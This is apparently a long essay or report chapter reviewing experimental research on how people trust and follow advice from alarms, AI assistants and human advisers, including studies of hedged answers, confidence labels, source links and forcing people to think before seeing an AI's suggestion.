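In Sah and colleagues' weight-guessing study, some people rated their advisers poorly but still moved most of the way towards the advisers' estimates. This can be reasonable, since researchers who study alarms have long known that a device can be wrong most of the times it sounds and still be well worth having. Conversely, people may rate an AI assistant as far more trustworthy than a human adviser, yet make much the same decision as people who talked to a human or to nobody.

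### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

An alarm gives its operator information both when it sounds and when it is silent. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people work with warning systems, called acting when an alarm sounds "compliance" and taking no action while it is silent "reliance." *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a review of this research, notes that both words describe only what people visibly do and don't imply that trust is the cause. Because "reliance" usually covers anything people do with advice, "acting on alarms" and "relying on silence" are clearer terms for Meyer's distinction.

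Suppose a machine has a fault in 1% of the hours it runs. Its alarm sounds in 95% of the hours with a fault (the hit rate) and in 5% of the hours without one (the false-alarm rate). Over 10,000 hours, the operator can expect:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No fault | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, or 16%. The alarm catches nearly all faults, but hours without a fault are 99 times as common as hours with one, so false alarms in a small share of them outnumber the real alarms. Only 5 of the 9,410 silent hours have a fault, or about 0.05%. That is about a nineteenth of the 1% risk the operator would face every hour without the alarm system.

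An operator who says this alarm is usually wrong is correct, but disconnecting it would be foolish. Suppose an inspection always finds a fault in time, and a missed fault costs as much as 200 inspections. Over the 10,000 hours, never inspecting would cost the equivalent of 20,000 inspections, and inspecting every hour would cost 10,000. Inspecting only when the alarm sounds would cost the equivalent of 1,590, from 590 inspections and five missed faults. At these rates, following the alarm is the cheapest policy whenever a missed fault costs between about 6 and 1,900 inspections.

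Designers usually set alarms to sound at the slightest deviation because they want to miss as few dangerous events as possible. If a more sensitive setting caught 99% of the faults but sounded in 15% of the hours without a fault, only 6% of the alarms would be real, while the chance of a fault during a silent hour would fall to about 0.01%. The operator should then trust the alarm less when it sounds and more when it is silent. A questionnaire that asks only "Do you trust this alarm?" cannot record both opinions.

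Operators don't always separate their trust in a system from their use of it. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people who often hear false alarms trust the system less, and then respond to it more slowly or less often. Researchers call this the cry wolf phenomenon. An operator who stops responding to the alarm in the example will ignore the 495 false alarms but also miss 95 real faults.

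False alarms do not always make people less likely to heed warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving-simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to heed collision warnings, and others in which drivers heeded them about as often whatever the false-alarm rate. One study found a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard. In the paper's own experiment with false alarms, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable.

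Counting how often people obey an alarm also doesn't show whether the alarm helps them. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* borrows a better measure from research on reminders for doctors, which compares how often people take a necessary action with and without the warning system. If they take it less often with the system, the warnings have backfired, regardless of how many warnings they obeyed.

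### Trust compared with self-confidence

Whether people use an automatic aid depends partly on how confident they are in doing the task themselves. In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation*, Lee and Moray (1994) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control manually or through automatic controllers, and asked how much they trusted the automation and how confident they were in their own manual control. People generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and otherwise took manual control. A model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's own habits accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in use of the three controllers.

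Two operators with the same low trust in a controller may therefore behave in opposite ways. If both rate their trust in it at 4 out of 10, an operator who rates her own skill at 3 will tend to leave it on, and one who rates his at 7 will tend to switch it off. Comparing the controller with oneself leads to good decisions only if both judgments are roughly accurate. Someone who is right 60% of the time should follow an aid that is right 70% of the time, but won't if she believes she is right 80% of the time.

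People can also lose trust in a reliable aid. In three studies reported in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003), students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might make mistakes. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the extra trust was unwarranted.

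### Labelling advice as coming from an AI

Experiments that label advice as coming from an AI can separate people's opinions of the adviser from their opinions of the advice. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023) reports four such experiments with 3,308 Americans. For one, the researchers took human experts' published answers to questions about problems such as global warming and pandemics, and asked ChatGPT the same questions. Each participant read one answer, either with no author named or with the author identified as a "human expert" or a "knowledgeable artificial intelligence bot".

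Participants rated how far they agreed with statements about the author's competence, such as "The author is knowledgeable of the subject", and about the text, such as "The text is credible". Without a label, they rated the AI and the human experts about equally competent, at 5.35 and 5.32 out of 7. When the label was visible, the AI's rating fell to 4.95 and the experts' rating did not change reliably. The labels made no detectable difference to ratings of the text or to whether people would share it with friends and family. For both of these measures, Böhm and colleagues could rule out an effect above a small size they had chosen as meaningful.

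Two further experiments used ChatGPT's advice on personal goals such as saving money and quitting smoking. Telling participants that ChatGPT wrote the advice again lowered their ratings of the author's competence, from 5.67 to 5.24 in one experiment and from 5.62 to 5.32 in the other, but not their ratings of the text. It also made no significant difference to whether they said they intended to follow the advice, but the researchers could not rule out a small effect, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence about the text. The researchers did not measure whether participants later saved money or stopped smoking.

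According to the paper's description of its method, people in the labelled conditions rated the text without knowing who wrote it. That alone would explain why the label had no effect on those ratings. "Labelled" is probably a mistake for "unlabelled", since the questions came in random order, but the discrepancy matters to the main result.

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, found that labels change opinions of the advice. They showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional patient asked about cholesterol, chest discomfort or freezing her eggs. Participants read that the answers came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Landrum told Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, that the advice was the same under every label. For the questions about cholesterol and chest discomfort,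 people rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 out of 5 when it was attributed to the nurse, 3.13 when it was attributed to the AI nurse and 3.21 when it was attributed to ChatGPT.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. A nurse can lose their licence, and advice about chest pain carries more risk than an essay on global warming. Landrum and colleagues also named the source in the credibility question and excluded anyone who could not identify it, so everyone who remained had the label in mind when rating credibility.

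Even in the health study, the label had less effect on whether people thought the patient should follow the advice than on how credible they found it. The largest gap between sources was 10% of the scale for credibility, but only 5% for following (3.36 against 3.20 on a scale from 1 to 4). The advice itself affected following more than the label did. Some participants read advice that matched common sense, while others read advice that was accurate but surprising, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux when the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Surprising advice scored about 9% of the scale lower on both questions, and the difference was larger for advice about chest discomfort than for advice about cholesterol.

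People can also rate AI-written text above human-written text, yet rate a text lower when it is labelled as AI-written. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 142 people health information written by professionals or by a language model, and sometimes labelled it with the wrong author. People trusted the model's text more than the professionals' text, but trusted text labelled "AI" less than text labelled as human. *Me vs. the machine?* reports a similar pattern for personal advice. People said they were averse to AI advice, yet rated AI-written advice as better and more effective than human-written advice. The advantage shrank when they knew the advice came from ChatGPT.

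A low opinion of AI advisers matters more when people choose whom to ask. In the last experiment by Böhm and colleagues, 1,004 people read an AI's answer and a human expert's answer about fake news without knowing which was which. On average, they rated the AI's answer higher, at 5.42 against 5.01. They then chose either the AI or the human to advise them on a different problem, before seeing any advice on it. Only 23% chose the AI if they still didn't know who had written the earlier answers, and only 32% did if they had been told.

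### Following an assistant that has been wrong

People in these label experiments mostly reported opinions and intentions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) recorded what people did with an AI's advice after it had misled them several times. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers after each conversation.

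The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the fourth used GPT-5. The table shows how often participants switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
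|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was very unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was very unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was sure of and had right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant was sure of and had right | No | 38% | 48% |

The 61% in the first row is the clearest case of people following a source they distrust. These participants had seen the assistant give four wrong answers in a row. When asked after the last conversation how likely they would be to follow the advisor's recommendations in real situations, they averaged 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people whose assistant had been right. The question measures a trusting intention, but these participants also said that the assistant was often wrong, at 5.6 out of 7.

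This behaviour was less gullible than it looks. The group had only 37 people, and they had almost no opinion on the fifth question. Their average confidence was so low that Jones and colleagues would have expected about 40% to switch by chance. The assistant was also right on that question for half of the participants, so someone who was only guessing lost little by switching. Participants earned nothing for accuracy and were not allowed to look anything up. They also gave their ratings after the last conversation, so some may have trusted the assistant more when they took its advice than when they filled in the survey.

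Self-confidence mattered here too, as it did in the pasteurisation plant. By the fourth conversation, when people felt sure about the questions, they accepted the bad assistant's answer in only 35% of disagreements. In the fifth, when they were unsure about the question, they accepted it in 61%. Their opinion of the assistant had probably not improved, because it had just been wrong again.

But self-confidence protects people from bad advice only when they are already right, and people who resist advice because they feel sure are often wrong. Across the four experiments, participants who started with the right answer were much harder to mislead if they were 90% sure of it than if they were 50% sure. In the initial survey, though, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, on questions the researchers had deliberately picked because people often get them wrong.

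When an assistant earns people's trust by being right, that trust can also make them easier to mislead. In the third row of the table, participants began with the right answer and were on average 95% sure of it. Two thirds of those whose assistant had been right four times let it persuade them to switch to a wrong one.

People may judge an adviser's record correctly without acting on it. In the last experiment, some participants had a human adviser, who also argued for assigned answers. They noticed when the adviser had been wrong more often, but switched to that adviser's answer 45% of the time, compared with 51% for one who had always been right. That difference could easily be chance. Participants with an AI adviser switched 55% of the time when it had been wrong more often and 90% when it had always been right. The human advisers with good records may have been less persuasive because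 they defended correct answers badly. One supported a true claim by saying that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall".

### Trusting an adviser without a change in behaviour

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found the opposite mismatch. Their participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, they talked it over with OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or got no advice. The researchers told participants truthfully which kind of adviser they had, but only 64% of those paired with a person believed they had talked to one. The results for trust, advice quality and donations were the same when the researchers excluded those who did not.

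Participants who had talked to the AI rated its trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7, while those with human advisers rated theirs at 4.35. The four items covered whether the adviser gave its best answer and was honest, competent and loyal to the participant, so they come close to the usual definition of trust. The difference was 0.92 standard deviations. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person with an AI adviser would give a higher rating than one with a human adviser about 74% of the time. Participants also rated the quality of the AI's advice higher, by 0.89 standard deviations. Among people who had talked to the AI, those who found it more trustworthy also tended to rate its advice higher, with a correlation of 0.76.

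The donations did not follow the ratings. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The experiment cannot rule out a modest effect. A calculation from the reported statistics suggests that AI advice, compared with no advice, could have changed the average donation by anything from a drop of about £10 to a rise of about £1.

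Participants could have followed the AI as closely as the human advisers, or more closely, and still donated about the same amount with either, because the suggestions were similar. When the advisers suggested an amount, the AI's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90. The similar donations therefore don't show that people trusted the AI but ignored it. Maier and colleagues think the AI adapted its suggestions to the person it was talking to. When they asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 tries.

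The decision also depended partly on personal preference. An adviser who knows how many nets £50 would buy still can't know how much a stranger wants to keep the money. People could therefore find the AI honest and well informed and still see no reason to change their plans. Their first choice strongly predicted their final one. By contrast, the questions in the study by Jones and colleagues had right answers, so people who didn't know them had reason to defer to someone who might.

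### Following advice without lasting benefit

People may also follow advice and gain little from it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked 2,302 people in the United Kingdom to talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received suggestions.

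The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and related matters into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up, the researchers detected no difference between the groups. The groups also gave similar answers when asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?"

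Within each group in Luettgau and colleagues' study, people who said they had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and their well-being improved more. The improvement that went with following advice was at least as large for hobbies as for problems, so it doesn't by itself show that the advice about problems worked. People ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better anyway. Some may also have reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it.

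The study used a pleasant chat that also contained advice as its comparison, so it cannot show how people would have fared with no conversation at all. A general well-being score could also miss a practical gain, such as a better-written job application. The researchers relied on people's own reports of what they had done. They found a gap between reported reliance and benefit, but they cannot tell whether people trusted the assistant, because they asked about the advice's safety, value and other qualities and not about trust.

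Some people may follow advice because it ends a difficult decision. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that people facing a moral dilemma followed advice as readily without reasons as with them, whether they were told it came from a chatbot or a moral adviser. The researchers suggest that advice offers an easy way out of the dilemma. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. People who only want the decision to be over may accept advice without an argument but reject it when the argument is bad.

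### When a low opinion changes what people do

Distrust has more effect when people can turn to another source. Most of the people who could choose between an AI and a human expert chose the human, even though they had preferred the AI's writing. The people who argued with an AI about physics could only keep their own guess or take the AI's answer, and many took the answer of an AI they rated poorly.

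When people can check advice, doing so is worthwhile if the chance that the advice is wrong, multiplied by the loss a mistake would cause, outweighs the time and effort of checking. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and an answer takes ten minutes to check. If a mistake would waste half an hour, the average loss from not checking is three minutes, so it makes sense to use the answer unchecked. If a mistake would waste five hours, the average loss is 30 minutes, and checking is better. Ten minutes matter more to someone with a heavy workload, so a busy employee may sensibly use answers that a colleague with the same opinion of the assistant would check.

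By this reasoning, people should be more careful when more is at stake, but the evidence that they are is mixed. In the health survey, people found advice slightly less credible when it concerned chest discomfort than when it concerned diet. But Luettgau and colleagues found no reliable link between the stakes of the AI's advice and whether people said they had followed it. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% reported following it. People with serious problems may also have a greater need for an answer. Because this study did not assign problems or stakes at random, we can't tell from it whether people followed the advice out of need or carelessness.

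People also need to find out when they have been misled. In the experiment where Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random, participants who never learned the right answers still had some sense of when the assistant was wrong. In the first four conversations, they accepted its answer in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But by the fifth conversation, those whose assistant had always been wrong were no more wary of it than those whose assistant had always been right.

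## Do people like an AI less when it helps them catch its mistakes?

People who never find out which of an AI's answers were right could still catch more mistakes if uncertain answers were marked. The simplest marker is a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but". Designers can also display a confidence score, link to sources, or make people think about a question before showing them the AI's answer. In one experiment with AI answers to medical questions, first-person hedges made people more accurate and less willing to use the AI, but did not change their trust in it. Other kinds of warning have lowered people's opinion of the AI less, or not at all.

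### Hedges in a medical search engine

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether an adult who has never had chickenpox can get shingles. Most people would not know the answers, and popular search engines did not give them immediately. Participants could consult any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and a fourth did not.

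The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose questions so that four of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. For a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and for a third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The answers were otherwise the same for all three groups, including their links to sources. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

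At the end, participants rated six statements measuring trust (whether the system was capable, honest and well-meaning) and four measuring trusting intention (whether they would depend on it).

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Trusting intention (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
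| Final answers that matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answers that were correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reliably changed everything in the table except trust. People were about a third of a standard deviation less inclined to depend on the system, but their accuracy was nearly nine percentage points higher. A company that asked users which version they would rather depend on would have picked the one that led to more wrong answers. Impersonal hedges shifted accuracy and agreement in the same directions as first-person hedges, but none of their differences from the unhedged version was statistically reliable.

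The average for trust may combine two small changes that cancelled out. When the system used first-person hedges, people rated its ability about 0.2 points lower and its honesty about 0.1 points higher. Kim and colleagues did not test these changes separately, and either could be due to chance. But both would fit if people heard "I'm not sure" as an honest admission of not knowing much.

The researchers did not measure perceived usefulness. The closest statement they used was that the system was "competent and effective in answering questions", which is about ability. Some people may have found the hedged answers less useful because they were less definite, while others may have found them more useful because the hedges suggested which answers to check.

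People were also partly right to want to use the system less. Their agreement fell most, from 3.46 to 2.97, on the statement "I can always rely on AI system A to find information". The system was wrong half the time, so people who agreed less with that statement were closer to the truth.

### Whether the hedged system was worth using

The people without the AI were the most accurate, and they took 1.57 minutes per question, compared with 2.13 for those who saw unhedged answers. Almost all of them searched the internet. They based an estimated 93% of their answers at least partly on their own searches, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged answers.

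Kim and colleagues then separated the questions that the AI got right from those it got wrong. When it was wrong, participants answered correctly 33.0% of the time if it didn't hedge, 47.8% if it hedged in the first person and 64.7% if they had no AI. First-person hedges therefore removed a little under half of the harm from wrong answers. When the AI was right, participants answered correctly 88.5% of the time without hedges, 90.2% with first-person hedges and 77.9% with no AI, so first-person hedges did not stop people from benefiting from correct answers.

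These figures suggest how accurate an AI would need to be to help. Compared with having no AI, the unhedged system raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 31.7 points when it was wrong. If people treated its answers the same way whatever its record, it would have to be right about 75% of the time to do more good than harm. With first-person hedges, the gain was 12.3 points and the loss 16.9, so the threshold would be about 58%. These thresholds are rough because people would probably treat a more accurate system differently. The researchers selected the questions and collected the answers in July 2023, so the 50% accuracy in the experiment is not an estimate of how often AI assistants are right.

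### Why "I'm not sure" did more than "it's not clear"

About nine in ten participants noticed the hedges of either kind, so overlooking them doesn't explain why the impersonal ones failed. The two kinds seem to have changed people's behaviour in different ways. When the system gave a wrong answer, people in the impersonal group answered correctly 48.0% of the time if the answer had a hedge and 32.8% if it did not, which is almost the same as for people who never saw a hedge. The impersonal group apparently took each hedge to apply only to that question.

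People who saw first-person hedges were more careful even with answers that had none. When the system's answer was wrong, they answered correctly 43.6% of the time if it had no hedge and 52.0% if it had one. Asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of them named a limitation of the system, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal hedges. One participant disliked that it was "very non-committal in its answers". Gaertig and Simmons found that people also think less of human advisers who say they are "not sure", but not of those who describe an uncertain event. If "I'm not sure" makes people doubt the speaker, it would make them more careful with all the answers and less eager to use the system again. The comparison of hedged and unhedged answers was exploratory, so this explanation needs further testing.

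Stronger wording can have much larger effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) recorded how often people relied on an AI's answer to a trivia question after different opening phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between similar phrases mean little.

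In the medical experiment, by contrast, people still agreed with about 73% of the answers with a first-person hedge. Those answers came with an explanation and sources, and people who worked without the AI happened to give the same answer as it 58% of the time. The trivia hedges also contained "maybe", and people had little else to go on. Zhou and colleagues found that *I'm not sure* was the most common hedge in chatbots' answers, so people's reactions to that phrase matter in practice.

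Readers can't learn from any of these hedges what is uncertain or how to find out. The cautious answer about ibuprofen included both, and the woman might find it more useful than a bare "I'm not sure". But the medical and trivia experiments did not test hedges that include this information.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts people's quick judgment at the moment they decide. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

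The forcing designs worked as follows:

- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
- People waited 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- People chose an answer on their own, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.

Two simpler designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one also showed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the simpler designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They identified the right ingredient 8% of the time with the simpler designs and 27% with the forcing designs. People who had no AI identified it 49% of the time on the same meals, so the forcing designs, like the hedges, removed only part of the harm.

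Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but their results support this only weakly. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.91 with the simpler designs and 3.72 with the forcing designs, and average agreement with "I would like to use this system frequently" was 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was statistically significant, although people found the forcing designs more complex.

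The stronger evidence for a trade-off is that people who trusted the AI more, or wanted to use it more, did worse when it was wrong. But this correlation could appear even if the designs had no effect on ratings, because someone who already trusts an AI is more likely to follow its wrong advice.

People who disliked the forcing designs also had a fair complaint, because the designs did not make people more accurate overall. People identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% with the simpler ones. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, and catching more of those errors should have added almost five points to the total. The total rose by only one point, so people probably did about five points worse when the AI was right, by rejecting some of its good suggestions.

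The extra effort may also suit some people better than others. Among participants who enjoyed hard thinking, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Effort can make a helpful method unpopular in other settings. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which students preferred passive teaching and thought it taught them more, although they learned more from active teaching.

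### The explanations people preferred

An earlier experiment by members of the same group measured perceived usefulness as well as trust and accuracy, which few studies do. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked 102 people to decide whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients in a meal. Sixty-five of them saw an AI's recommendations with two kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session. One listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar.

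| | Ingredient lists | Similar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| "This AI helped me assess the percent fat content" (1–5) | 3.92 | 3.65 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

The difference in helpfulness narrowly missed statistical significance. But when participants had to choose, 68% said the AI with ingredient lists was more helpful, 65% trusted it more and 63% preferred it. People thus tended to trust the AI they found more useful, even though they were worse at catching its mistakes.

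The photographs could help people spot a mistake quickly. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the photographs it offered as similar did not look like the meal. Checking an ingredient list means comparing each item with the picture. The researchers suspect that people found this tiring, skipped it and accepted the recommendation. People may also have thought the AI was more competent because its list was harder to follow.

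In this experiment, people were about as accurate with the lists they preferred as with photographs. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, so the figures in the table work out to an overall accuracy of about 73% with lists and 74% with photographs, and the researchers found no reliable difference. The gap would be larger with an AI that made more mistakes.

People's preference also depended on what they were doing. When the researchers asked 183 other people to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own, 62% preferred the photographs. So did eight of 11 people who did the original task while talking through their reasoning. In both cases people had to pay attention to the explanations, which they could otherwise ignore. People inspecting an AI may therefore rate it differently from people using it to get a job done.

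Explanations sometimes improve both people's ratings of an AI and their accuracy. Compared with people who saw only the AI's recommendations, those who also saw explanations found it more helpful (3.78 against 3.26), trusted it more (3.56 against 3.17) and answered correctly more often (74% against 68%). However, misleading explanations can also raise trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations were misleading as when they revealed the bias.

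### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

An AI's answer can contain several claims, so a designer might mark only the doubtful ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people and eight difficult medical questions, half of which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly. Some participants saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, some saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and the rest saw the answers with no sign of uncertainty.

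Highlights showing how much probability the model had given each word it wrote made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time instead of 67%. Agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the highlights did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A model can give a word low probability just because a synonym would also fit, and it can give high probability to every word of a false statement. People may also have assumed that everything unmarked was correct.

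The diagram did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but it made them check less. They opened a link for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% among people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Even so, participants' written comments were largely positive about the diagram, as they were about the single score. Comments on the highlighted words were divided.

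None of the displays reliably changed accuracy or rated trust. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the confidence scores were too high to help, and that the questions were hard even for people who checked. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident in the final answers, but got only half of them right.

In other studies, highlighting has helped people without lowering their opinion of the AI. *Judging interactions of a Chatbot* (Kellij and Kerstholt) cites an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which colour-coded uncertainty improved accuracy without changing how reliable people thought the system was. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Do and colleagues, who highlighted parts of answers according to how factual they were. Users found these answers easier to check and trusted them more than answers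 without highlights.

### Confidence labels and source links

Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, in which 5,151 American AI users looked at a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was either correct or clearly wrong, such as advice to water snake plants every day. Most participants also saw a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or a combination of these. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the answer was right.

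Before learning which answers were correct, people rated the accuracy of correct answers only slightly higher than that of wrong ones (3.78 against 3.63 out of 5). They also rated answers slightly higher with a high-confidence cue than with a low-confidence one (3.77 against 3.62). An honest warning of low confidence therefore lowered people's opinion of an answer only slightly. The type of confidence indicator also had a small effect on trust, which was lowest when the chatbot showed a percentage.

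Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a reliable difference to trust. Among those who had seen a confidence cue, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The fall after a wrong answer was larger, on average, for those who had seen a high-confidence cue than for those who had seen a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues see this as a penalty for confident errors, and one person they interviewed said such an error would make them "very mad". But high-confidence cues had also produced more favourable ratings at the start, so part of the larger fall may have just cancelled out those higher ratings.

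The experiment shows what happens when a researcher tells people the truth, not when people open a link and judge for themselves. Many people don't open links at all. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for roughly two thirds of the answers, but they clicked a link for only about one third. Some apparently read only the titles. One said that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, "I assumed it was the right answer".

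A link can make an answer more credible even if nobody checks the link. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kim and others in which adding sources made people more confident and seemed to make the AI's answer more credible. People who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on the answer, though some still followed wrong answers.

Opening a link can also damage trust in the AI. Some people Warren and colleagues interviewed had followed links to pages that did not exist, and participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study took broken links as evidence that the AI made mistakes. These comments come from only a few people, so we can't tell from them how much users' trust in an AI typically rises or falls when they check its sources.

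### Why an answer without a hedge can seem surer than it should

An AI that doesn't mention its confidence may still seem confident. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* describes seven experiments in which people watched humans and artificial agents make decisions, then judged how confident each one was. They rated the artificial agents as more confident than humans who had performed equally well. The researchers registered all seven experiments in advance, according to the abstract of an earlier version, *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*.

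The effect appeared for visual judgments and general knowledge, but not for recognising emotions. When the researchers changed people's beliefs about an agent's accuracy, people also changed their estimates of its confidence. People seem to assume that computers are good at factual questions and infer that they are sure of their answers. The experiments compared matched decisions, not identical passages of advice with different labels, so they don't show that a paragraph sounds more confident when people think an AI wrote it.

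If the same tendency applies to chatbots, people will assume that answers without hedges are confident. Consistent with this, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers. They call the difference between what models know and what people think they know the "calibration gap" (UC Irvine, 2025). Steyvers said developers could train models to give explanations that help people judge uncertainty.

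Hedges can also disappear before an answer reaches its reader. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that cautious language became more assertive as texts were passed repeatedly from one AI to another. Readers rated the final version of a hedged text as more credible, trustworthy and convincing than the original. They also rated its level of confidence as more appropriate (4.74 against 3.72), although the evidence behind it had not improved.

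The loss of hedges can't fully explain the higher ratings, because readers also preferred the final version of a text that had been assertive from the start. The AIs had presumably improved the style of both texts. Trust rose more here than trusting intention, which is what readers said they would do. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges lowered trusting intention and left trust almost unchanged.

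### Warnings that people miss or already expect

Kellij and Kerstholt found no reliable effect of uncertainty cues on trust in an experiment with 606 people. Participants watched a video of under two minutes in which a first responder asked a chatbot about an emergency. Some learned beforehand that the chatbot was about 75% reliable. Others learned this and also saw each of its statements in dark or light blue, depending on how certain the statement was. The rest received no information about reliability. Average trust ranged only from 4.71 to 4.97 out of 7 across the groups.

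Only 48% to 63% of participants who received information about the chatbot's reliability remembered it, while about 90% of Kim and colleagues' participants noticed the hedges. The information also gave most people little reason to change their opinion, because it was close to what they already believed. Participants who received none put the chatbot's reliability at about 69% on average, and those who had read that it was 75% reliable gave estimates between 70% and 73%.

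The result also conflicts less with the medical experiment than it seems to. Both studies drew their trust questions from the same questionnaire, and in both, beliefs about the system hardly changed. Kim and colleagues found that people were less willing to depend on the system. Kellij and Kerstholt asked what people would do about the emergency, such as whether they would send in a team, but did not report a separate measure of willingness to use the chatbot. Their participants also watched someone else use the chatbot, so they had no answers of their own to get wrong.

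### Hedges that match the mistakes

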